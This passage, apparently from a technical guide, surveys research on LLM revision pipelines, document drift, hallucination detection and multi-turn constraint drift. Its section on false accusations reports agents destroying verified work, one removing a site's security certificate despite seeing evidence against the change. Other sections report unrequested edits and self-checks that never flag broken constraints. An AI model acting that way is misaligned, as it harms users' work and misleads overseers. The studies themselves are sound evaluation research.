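Suppose an answer contains ten claims and the checker flags one, the threshold of 175 beats per minute. The pipeline can reject the answer, which lowers coverage but can't create a new error. It can rewrite the flagged claim and have a program insert the new sentence, which leaves the other nine claims unchanged. Or it can ask the generator for the whole answer again with the threshold corrected, in which case the generator must also reproduce the nine correct claims. If each correct claim has a 1% chance of going wrong in each round, about 9% of answers acquire a new error in the first round, and about 36% have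 acquired one after five rounds.

Watts and Sokol's system writes each draft from scratch instead of revising the last one. Errors therefore can't accumulate across drafts, but the system also discards the claims it has already checked.

Whether a round of revision helps on balance depends on two rates that Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured for 29 open-weight models. The harm rate h is the share of correct answers that revision makes wrong, and the recovery rate r is the share of wrong answers that it makes correct. If a share a of the answers is correct beforehand, then:

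change in accuracy = (1 − a)·r − a·h

Revision lowers accuracy when the initial accuracy is above r / (r + h), where r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and h is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. For example, when Llama-3.1-70B reconsidered its answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages, it corrected 122 of 349 wrong answers (35%) and made 159 of 2,921 correct answers wrong (5.4%). The break-even point for those rates is about 87%, so accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2%.

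A generator in a review pipeline may be right about 95% of its claims. If the same rates applied to it in every round, revising everything would reduce that share to 92% after one round and 88% after three. At 95%, revision increases accuracy only if the recovery rate is more than 19 times the harm rate. This is a strong reason to revise only what a checker has flagged. About half of the flagged claims in the cardiology audit were wrong, so revision there would help if the recovery rate were merely higher than the harm rate.

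### The round-trip test

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures drift over many rounds using pairs of edits that undo each other. In one pair, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference in content is an error. Without such pairs, someone would normally have to write a correct version of the document for every round.

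The DELEGATE-52 benchmark contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each set has a main document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that the edits don't need. A model carries out ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, each in a new session without access to the earlier ones.

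After each round trip, a program written for the field converts the document into structured data and scores its similarity to the original from 0 to 100. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it a lot.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. Over 20 interactions, the models lost half of their score on average, and the three best lost about a quarter. The last two columns of the table show how many runs had at least one large failure, defined as a drop of 10 points or more in a single round trip.

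| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 4 | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by 2 | By 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 93.5 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 7% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 90.1 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 14% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 14% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 86.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 19% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 80.9 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 15% | 72% |

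Results varied widely by field. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98 on Python code after 20 interactions, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because the document still looks complete.

### Why a short test misses the drift

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two interactions (91.5 and 91.1) but ended almost 16 points apart. The early scores did not predict this gap. If each model had kept losing the same proportion of its score in every round trip, GPT-5 would have ended at 41 and Kimi at 39.

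One reason a short test can mislead is that the damage comes in large, rare steps. Large failures account for about 80% of the total loss, and between them a document often survives a round trip almost intact. An average of 91 after one round trip therefore reflects many undamaged documents and a few badly damaged ones. Kimi had more large failures than GPT-5 after one round trip, but fewer by the end. A short test also tries only one of the five to ten pairs of edits on each document, so it can miss the edits that a model handles badly. Nor does it test how a model handles a document that is already damaged. Some early errors made a later edit impossible by removing material it needed.

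Document length and irrelevant files also have little effect at first but a larger one after many interactions. Each extra 1,000 tokens of document lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score by 0.4 points after two interactions and 6.3 after 20. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 lost content more slowly, but its score still fell to 58.7, with no sign of levelling off.

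According to *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), current benchmarks for AI research assistants score only the first report, although users often ask for changes and the assistant then works from its earlier drafts.

### Criticism of the test and evidence from newer models

In the main experiment, models had to write out the entire edited document, so they could introduce an error in any line. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse, by an average of 6 points. This set-up is open to criticism because it didn't require the models to make small edits. GPT-5.4 still wrote files out itself about as often as it changed them with code, and GPT-4.1 used code only 10% of the time.

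*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from the researchers' employer, Microsoft, describes the benchmark as a stress test and the tool set-up as unrepresentative of commercial products. It says those products can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. This is plausible, but the note gives no measurements to support it.

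The 25% loss is also a poor predictor of losses in a pipeline that corrects individual claims. The hardest edits in the benchmark reorganised a whole document, such as by splitting and merging it, and nobody reviewed the result between steps. The score measures similarity, not the number or severity of false claims, so a deleted paragraph and an invented figure can lower it by the same amount. However, the test can miss some errors, because a model that carries out only part of an edit has less to undo. An automatic judge found that models did this in about one step in six. The benchmark does establish that errors can accumulate unnoticed over many rounds, and that good results in the first round are weak evidence of good results in the tenth.

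The newest GPT model in these results, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. Scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months, so later models would probably lose less.

However, single edits by a newer system suggest that unwanted changes still occur. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested three AI products on 170 spreadsheet, presentation and document tasks, and checked the requested change separately from everything that should have stayed the same. OpenAI's Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol, made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks, but in eight of them it also made a hidden worksheet visible. It made every required update in 49 medium tasks, but five of those still failed.

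On the 50 hard tasks, which involve linked changes across three files, no product met all the requirements. The strict checks may reject some acceptable alternatives, and no independent reviewers judged the files. A hidden worksheet becoming visible is rarely a severe error, but an unrequested change in 8 of 50 simple edits matters in a pipeline that makes many edits in a row.

### Damage after a false accusation

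Revision often starts with a report that something is wrong, and the report may be mistaken. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents respond to mistaken reports. An agent is a language model that can act on files and services as well as write text. In each of the 365 tasks, the agent starts from verifiably correct work that it has either just completed or taken over as a finished job with saved records. A message then falsely blames the work for a later problem, without proposing a fix.

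The agent can find evidence that supports the existing work but not the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. In one task, a manager blames a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. The agent can see that no replacement exists and that removing the certificate would leave the site without secure connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway. When a program replayed 60 connections to the site to measure the harm, all of them failed.

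Across 14 models, agents damaged correct work in between 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and acted on it. Stronger models more often found and cited evidence supporting the work but still made the harmful change, as Claude Opus 5 did in 59% of its damaging runs. Showing a model the supporting passage may therefore not be enough to protect a correct claim.

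On average, agents resisted with evidence about 7 percentage points less often when they had completed and verified the work themselves in the same session than when they had inherited it.

Mao and colleagues tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to have new, checkable evidence before deleting or reversing verified work. The second blocked such actions until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed them. The third applied the same block only when the recent record showed signs that the agent had accepted false blame or overlooked evidence.

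| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent accepted the blame | Runs with damage | Average share of replayed events that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Block on destructive actions | 23.1% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Block triggered by warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% | 8.9% |

All three safeguards worked well by this measure, but every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that never changed anything would get a perfect score. Mao and colleagues leave testing justified accusations to future work, so it's unclear how many real corrections the safeguards would also prevent. The tasks are closest to cases in which a checker calls a claim unverifiable, and differ from ordinary grounding checks, where the source can usually settle a dispute about a number.

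### Whether models can correct themselves

Researchers have debated since 2023 whether intrinsic self-correction works, meaning whether a model can improve an answer by reconsidering it without new information. That year, Huang and colleagues reported that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks this way. They and others objected that some successes in earlier papers depended on feedback derived from the correct answers, which a real system wouldn't have. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found no earlier work that showed success on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model. It found that correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, and that training on large amounts of data could also enable it.

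Later results are more favourable to self-correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning, mathematics and coding, reports that newer models increasingly correct themselves, with smaller gains from each further round. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found that, taken together, the models improved on every benchmark.

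The gains were largest where an answer is easy to check. One such task was the hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A second pass removed 66% of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On difficult multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong. Its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4%, but more than a quarter of its initially correct answers became wrong.

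Zhang's results are more mixed. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 that used yes-or-no questions about passages, the task most like checking a claim against a source. On that task, all five revision instructions that Zhang compared lowered average accuracy, though the neutral one lowered it least. Forceful instructions to change the answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

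Studies therefore disagree largely because they test different tasks. Reconsideration helps when the model can verify an answer more reliably than it produced it. A model that misremembers a threshold in a guideline has no such advantage, because it would check the threshold against the same faulty memory. Reviewing the answer again without the source is a weak safeguard against grounding errors.

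*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates correction into detecting that an error exists, locating it and fixing it. A good outside checker can detect and locate errors that the generator misses, but the generator still has to fix them.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the revision step by testing 19 models on writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count with certain phrases kept. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

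Starting from the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three other small models, so better first drafts didn't fully explain the differences. Size alone didn't explain them either, since Llama 3.1 8B did better than the much larger Qwen3 32B.

Claude Opus 5 also succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the strongest models can act on exact feedback almost perfectly, at least in tasks like these. Factual review is harder because the feedback is inexact. The cardiology checker, for example, raised false alarms.

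### Editing only the flagged claims

The surest way to protect correct text is to prevent the model from changing it. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a contract for each edit. The contract specifies the version of the document that the edit starts from, the files it may change, the maximum number of changed lines and the exact passages that must stay unchanged. A program rejects any edit that breaks the contract. For the cardiology answer, a contract could allow changes only to the sentence with the threshold.

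Researchers tested five methods on documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and deliberately introduced faults after the model's edit but before the final save. In two of the methods, the model submitted a patch (a list of changes) without a contract.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without further checks | 46 of 180 | 132 |
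| Patch tied to the text it replaces | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Contract written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Small edits alone weren't enough, since both kinds of plain patch let most of the faults through. The contracts stopped them because a program checked the final result. Git, the standard tool for merging changes to files, combined the edits without a conflict in 176 of 180 runs but let 123 faults into the saved files. The faults were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how many natural errors a contract would stop. A contract also cannot check whether the replacement sentence is true.

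Restricting edits has a drawback when other claims depend on the flagged one. Suppose the answer also states that an episode at 172 beats per minute doesn't count because it falls below the threshold. Once the threshold is corrected to 170, that statement is wrong, and a contract that forbids changing it will preserve the error. In Wu and Wu's tests, an AI product made a similar error when it changed a rule so that flights 15 minutes late counted as delayed, but left a 15-minute delay listed as on time in the summary. In *EditPropBench* (2026), which tests whether models carry a factual change through a scientific paper, the best system missed about 30% of the dependent claims in the hardest group. The pipeline should therefore recheck the whole answer after each correction, even when it edited only one sentence.

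### Comparing each version with the original

Comparing each version with the previous one shows only the latest changes. If a pipeline allows unexplained changes of up to 5% per round, ten rounds that each lose 3% of the content will all pass, even though together they remove more than a quarter of it. Comparing every version with the first one shows the cumulative loss. The DELEGATE-52 failures suggest that round-by-round comparison is also useful, because most of the loss came in sudden large drops.

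Comparing a revised draft with the first draft requires a list of approved corrections, since otherwise the comparison would flag every successful correction as a loss. It also requires the source, because the first draft may contain grounding errors, which a revision that matched it perfectly would preserve.

A language model is a poor choice for comparing a revised document with the original. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well documents had survived editing and compared its ratings with their own scores. When the two versions were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores. A program that extracts and compares the numbers, names and grades of recommendation in both versions would do better on the errors that matter most here. *PatchWrite* (2026), a system for editing scientific manuscripts, replaces the saved file only when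 the new version passes its checks on formatting, citations and numbers, so a failed round leaves the last good version in place.

### Capping the number of rounds

Jiang and colleagues found no single best number of revision rounds. On tasks that required particular words in particular places, most of the gains came early, while on exact word counts some models were still improving near the eighth revision. Repeated drafts were a better sign than the number of rounds that further revision would fail. Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the task, produced an exact copy of an earlier draft. Among word-count runs that had not succeeded after four revisions, the odds of later success were about one twentieth as high for runs with only repeats as for similar runs with none. A pipeline can therefore stop revising as soon as a draft repeats.

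Clearing the earlier conversation helped models stop repeating themselves but seldom helped them finish the task. For runs already stuck on word counts, it raised the final success rate by 11 percentage points to 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, and by 5 points to 8% for GLM-4 9B.

In the earlier example of a generator that is right 95% of the time, revising every answer does more damage in the first round than in any later one, so a cap on the number of rounds does not prevent the most harmful one. If an answer still fails review at the cap, the pipeline has to withhold it or refer it to a person, because running out of rounds is no evidence that the answer is right.

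### Keeping the first version when the evidence is unclear

A pipeline can require clear evidence before any change and otherwise keep the original wording. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B had to decide whether to keep or change its answers to 1,319 arithmetic problems, and the original answer was kept if the decision was unclear. The model changed none of the answers it reviewed, which preserved all 533 correct answers but left every wrong one uncorrected.

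Zhang also tried a program that predicts from the first answer whether revision will help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the questions about passages, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the program selected raised it to 86.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, selective revision left accuracy at 56.1%, although revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because some records are incomplete.

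Keeping the first version protects correct claims from mistaken objections, but it also leaves severe errors in place. The pipeline should therefore decide which wording to keep separately from whether to release the answer. If the source doesn't settle an objection and the claim could cause serious harm, the pipeline can keep the original wording and refer the claim to a person, with the objection and the passages the checker consulted.

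## Self-contradiction as evidence of error

Checking a claim against its source requires finding the right passage and reading it correctly. Contradictions are evidence of error that a reviewer can find without the source, by comparing a model's claims with one another. If an answer gives the minimum rate for an atrial high-rate episode as 170 beats per minute in one sentence and 175 in another, at least one figure is wrong.

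If two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so a contradiction is a good reason to flag an answer. Agreement is a poor reason to accept one, because claims that agree can both be false. A contradiction does not show which claim is false, or whether both are, so someone still has to consult the source. The source may also contradict itself and support both claims, as when two doctors enter different doses in a patient's record.

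### Where contradictions occur

A model can contradict itself within a single answer. *Lost in Stories* (2026) tests for this with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and its checker pairs the passages that conflict. The same approach could work on a long patient summary.

A reviewer has to ask a model the same question more than once to see whether its answers contradict each other. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) compared ten answers to each question. When asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and domain validation, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality, even though they contradicted each other.

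In a conversation, a later turn can contradict an earlier one that the reader has already acted on. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates conversations with planted flaws, gives a subtle example in which a "primary factor" later becomes "one of several factors".

Answers often differ without contradicting each other. "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" differ only in wording, as *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) notes. Answers can also differ in detail. Two runs of Gemini 3.1 recommended the same default file permissions for Linux, but only one added stricter settings for private data. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether models play a character consistently, tells its judge to choose the reading that avoids a conflict whenever a statement allows one. This rule reduces false alarms, but it would probably also make the judge miss some subtle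 shifts like the one in *RankJudge*.

A model may also have a good reason to change its answer. *AbductionBench* (2026) counts a contradiction in a chain of reasoning only if the model never acknowledges or resolves it. In a conversation, the reason for the change matters too. Moving from 175 to 170 is justified if the user has supplied the current guideline, but if the model switches to 175 only because the user insists, acknowledging the change doesn't make the new answer right.

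A model can also err by failing to change its answer. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos while receiving clues one at a time. When a new clue ruled out a model's previous answer, 14 open-weight models repeated that answer 29% to 65% of the time, and four frontier models did so 15% to 29% of the time. A test that rewarded only consistency would count these repeated answers as successes.

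### How sampling-based detection works

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Sampling-based detection assumes that these answers will agree on a fact the model has learned and differ where it is guessing. SelfCheckGPT (2023) was an early method of this kind. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it samples several more answers and measures how far they disagree with each sentence of the original answer.

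Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. It measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The system samples several answers and uses an entailment classifier to group them, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It then calculates the share p of answers in each group and adds up over the groups:

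semantic entropy = −Σ p · log p

Suppose three of five answers give the threshold as 170, one gives 175 and one gives 180. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95 (using natural logarithms), against a maximum of 1.61 if all five differed. If all five answers agree, the entropy is zero, whether they give 170 or 175.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using answers from four open-weight models and five samples per question. It reports AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50%. The table shows the range across the four models. Perplexity, included for comparison, measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of a single answer.

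| Method | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier | 63–74% | 61–71% | 59–70% |
| Semantic entropy | 59–66% | 51–61% | 52–56% |
| Perplexity | 67–76% | 62–74% | 54–64% |

These are weak results for a safeguard against severe errors, especially on summarizing and answering from documents, the tasks closest to grounding. On question answering, perplexity did better than both sampling methods for all four models and needed only one answer. But it requires the model's word probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as right or wrong, so some labels may be mistaken.

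Changing a question's context can reveal more than repeating the question. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, they preceded a question about a singer's 2019 record with the remark that artists can release records in any year of their career. They compared 30 answers to the original question with 30 answers to the altered versions. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this method had an AUROC of 82.3%, compared with 79.2% for plain resampling. On school-level statistics questions, AUROC rose only from 57.7% to 59.7%. Many of the answers to those questions were wrong in the same way whatever the context.

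### Errors that sampling misses

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time. If five samples are independent, all five give that answer in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of trials. The detector then has no disagreement to flag. A majority vote does even worse, because the wrong answer gets at least three of the five votes in 99% of trials.

With 15 samples, the chance that all the answers agree falls to 21% for a model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, but is still 86% for one that gives it 99% of the time. A model that learned a threshold from an outdated guideline could easily repeat it that consistently.

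Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, calling an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 AUROC on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow largely from the definition, since answers with the same meaning have almost no semantic entropy. A more informative result is that larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so sampling may miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

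A second model can catch some of these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This low rate isn't directly comparable to the widespread agreement on wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong options, while Tan's questions allowed any answer and the second model had to repeat the error in every sample. Tan and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect errors from a model's internal activity. Adding a second model's internal activity raised their AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.86 to 0.79–0.93.

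Errors can also become more stable within a single long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined runs of false claims by four small Qwen3 models and compared the first claim in each run with those that immediately followed it. The later claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones, yet their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model treating its first false claim as settled and continuing from it confidently. A detector is therefore most likely to notice the first false claim, and a pipeline that finds one should treat the claims after it as suspect even if their scores look normal.

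Sampling can also produce false alarms. *SAC3* (2023) describes a case in which ChatGPT's main answer was correct but several more random samples were wrong, so their disagreement would have counted against the correct answer.

Rephrasing the question exposes some errors that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become right under a different wording from those that recur under every wording. It calls the recurring kind "confabulations", a word the semantic entropy literature uses for errors that vary. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that varying the prompt produced inconsistent results on more than half of some benchmarks, including the medical benchmark Med-HALT. They conclude that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". This is a fair description of methods that only compare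 samples, so a low inconsistency score should never exempt a claim from a check against the source.

### Testing a conversation

A tester can check whether a conversation changes a model's answers by asking the same question early in the conversation, late in it and in a fresh session. The fresh session shows how the model answers without the conversation. The table gives the most likely explanation for each of four patterns of answers when the guideline's figure is 170.

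| Early | Late | Fresh session | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 175 | 170 | Something in the conversation led to an error |
| 175 | 175 | 170 | An early error persisted |
| 175 | 170 | 170 | The model corrected an early error, perhaps without telling the reader |
| 175 | 175 | 175 | The error is stable, and only the source reveals it |

Each question needs several runs, because answers vary even when nothing has changed. If the user supplied new evidence during the conversation, the fresh session should include it, or the test would count a justified change as an error. Asking the question early can also influence the late answer, because the model may copy its earlier one. A parallel conversation that omits the early question shows how much of the agreement comes from copying.

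The tester then splits the answers into claims and compares them with one another and with the source. Ten answers with eight claims each give 80 claims, or 3,160 pairs to compare. *SKG-Eval* (2026) reduces the work by keeping a running graph of all the model's claims and comparing each new claim only with earlier claims on related subjects. It can miss a contradiction if the system fails to recognise that two differently worded claims are about the same thing.

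### Citations that change or vanish

Citations are convenient for this kind of test because a program can often match them across turns. Seetha Ram (2025), in *Citation Drift*, gave four Llama models 12 paragraphs based on 36 real scientific papers. Over five turns, the models had to summarise a paragraph and list its references, explain how each reference supported the text, rewrite the text for graduate students, simplify it for a 12-year-old and add three related papers. They had to give references in a fixed format every turn.

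Seetha Ram measured stability as the number of references that appeared in both of two consecutive turns, divided by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The fabrication rate is the share of references that were invented or incorrect.

| Model | Stability | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.481 | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 0.000 | 76.2% |
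| Llama 4 Scout | 0.000 | 85.6% |

The most stable model did not have the lowest fabrication rate, so stability and accuracy need separate measures. Even a perfect model would have a stability below 1, because the last turn adds references. If a paragraph has three references and the last turn adds three more, stability is 3/6 for that step and averages 0.875 over the four steps.

The study is more useful for its method than as a measurement of current models, and its exact figures deserve little weight. The "240 conversations" in the paper are 48 conversations of five turns each. The paper's formula makes the drift rate equal to one minus stability, which is 0.519 for Llama 4 Maverick, but the paper reports 0.197. Some of the apparent changes may be differences in format that the matching program failed to recognise.

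*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A separate language model writes two follow-up questions for each, so every conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. On a sample of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether the source existed and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

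The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search had a rate of 38.2%. These models date from late 2025, and Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, so the rates don't describe ordinary use today. Search mainly helped the models cite real, correct sources. On research questions, Opus 4.5 with search gave a wrong or non-existent source for 7% of claims, but the source failed to support 29.5% of claims.

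Hallucination rates rose in later turns on the three subjects that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. A consistency check would count each repeated error as agreement. In programming, the rate fell over the turns, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower. The questions changed from turn to turn, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of a different question. Repeating the same question would separate the two effects.

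### Dropping an agreed constraint

Some answers conflict with something the assistant accepted earlier without stating anything false. Suppose a doctor tells an assistant that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the assistant acknowledges it. Ten turns later, the doctor asks how to treat the patient's infection, and the assistant recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin that could kill this patient. The treatment guideline may well list amoxicillin for that infection, so the recommendation passes a check against it. A search for contradictory facts also finds nothing, because the assistant never denied the allergy.

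Kawada (2026) measured this kind of failure in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, using 816 logic, scheduling and seating problems. Each turn adds up to three constraints, such as that Bob is not available on Tuesday. A system records the constraints, and a logic program checks whether they can all hold together and whether the model's latest answer satisfies them. If either check fails, the model gets up to two more attempts with feedback. Of the errors that remained, 98% to 100% were answers that broke a recorded constraint even though the constraints were consistent with one another.

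The design partly explains that share. Every problem has a solution, so the record can become contradictory only if the system misreads a constraint. The fall in accuracy over the conversation is more informative. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was right 93% of the time at the first turn and 40% at the tenth. Later answers have to satisfy more constraints, so much of this decline would occur even if the model followed each constraint as reliably as before. If every turn's constraints had the same 7% risk of failure as the first turn's, accuracy would fall to 48% by the tenth.

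Kawada attributes the failures to forgetting, but Kruthof (2026) shows in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* that a model can break constraints it can still recite. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints. In one condition, the user kept asking for improvements, such as making the proposal more novel. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the constraints, which the models did almost perfectly.

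Their proposals often departed from the constraints anyway. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, between 7.9% (GPT-5.4) and 93.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) of such conversations ended with a broken or stretched constraint. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. In most of the departures Opus found, the proposal stretched a constraint rather than clearly breaking it. Human raters, who reviewed a smaller sample, found at least one outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

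Asking the models to check their own work did not help. In the cases Kruthof examined, the constraint checklists in the models' final messages never flagged a constraint that the judge considered broken or stretched. Reminding the models of the brief during the conversation reduced the failure rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B.

A pipeline should therefore keep its own list of agreed constraints, treat it as part of the source material and compare every new answer with it. If the user withdraws a constraint, the pipeline removes it from the list so that a justified change doesn't trigger an alarm. Ordinary programs could check 104 of the 234 constraints in Kruthof's briefs. The others require judgement, and a language model may be too lenient. When people and an automatic judge assessed the same 486 constraints, people found 27 outright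 violations and the judge found none.

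## Telling drift from random variation

A pipeline that passes all its tests in March and fails some in June may have got worse, or may have given different answers by chance. Drift over revision rounds or conversation turns happens within a single job, where a reviewer can compare the text before and after. A pipeline can also drift between test dates without anyone on the team changing it, so the team has to work out whether anything changed and, if so, what.

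### What can change between two test dates

Most teams reach a model by name over the internet, and the provider can change what runs behind that name. According to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the provider can change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), their numerical precision, and the software and hardware that run it. When the paper's monitoring system flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

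Faults can have the same effect as deliberate changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs in Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic reported in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Providers also add their own standing instructions to every conversation. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), altered versions of such instructions went live in the chatbot Grok three times in 2025.

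Drift can also come from the team's own changes, such as editing the prompt, loading a new edition of a guideline or adjusting the search. Users may start asking about a new drug, which can raise the error rate even if every component works as before.

The judge that scores the test can change too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade the same student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. All five upgrades shifted the scores by more than chance would explain, one of them by 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school that made that upgrade could mistake the shift for a change in its pupils' writing. Grading essays is a looser task than checking facts, but a new fact-checking judge can also be stricter or more lenient about what counts as support.

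Revising the program that runs the tests can change the verdicts on individual tests even when the model's weights stay fixed. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) reports this for models that predict how an environment will develop.

### Holding everything but one part fixed

A regression set is a fixed set of test questions that the team reruns to check for new factual errors and other breaches of the rules. Zhou recommends filling it with core tasks and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or the document collection changes. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones.

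To find the cause of a change, the team also needs to store the passages, answers and verdicts from earlier runs, and to keep the judge's model, instructions and settings the same. The team can then change one part at a time.

| What the team runs | What a changed result points to |
|---|---|
| Today's judge on stored answers | The judge |
| Today's model on stored passages, with the old prompt and frozen judge | The model or the system that runs it |
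| The same test with the new prompt | The prompt |
| The whole pipeline on stored questions, if the tests above show no change | The search or the documents |
| The whole pipeline on recent users' questions, if the stored questions show no change | The users' questions |

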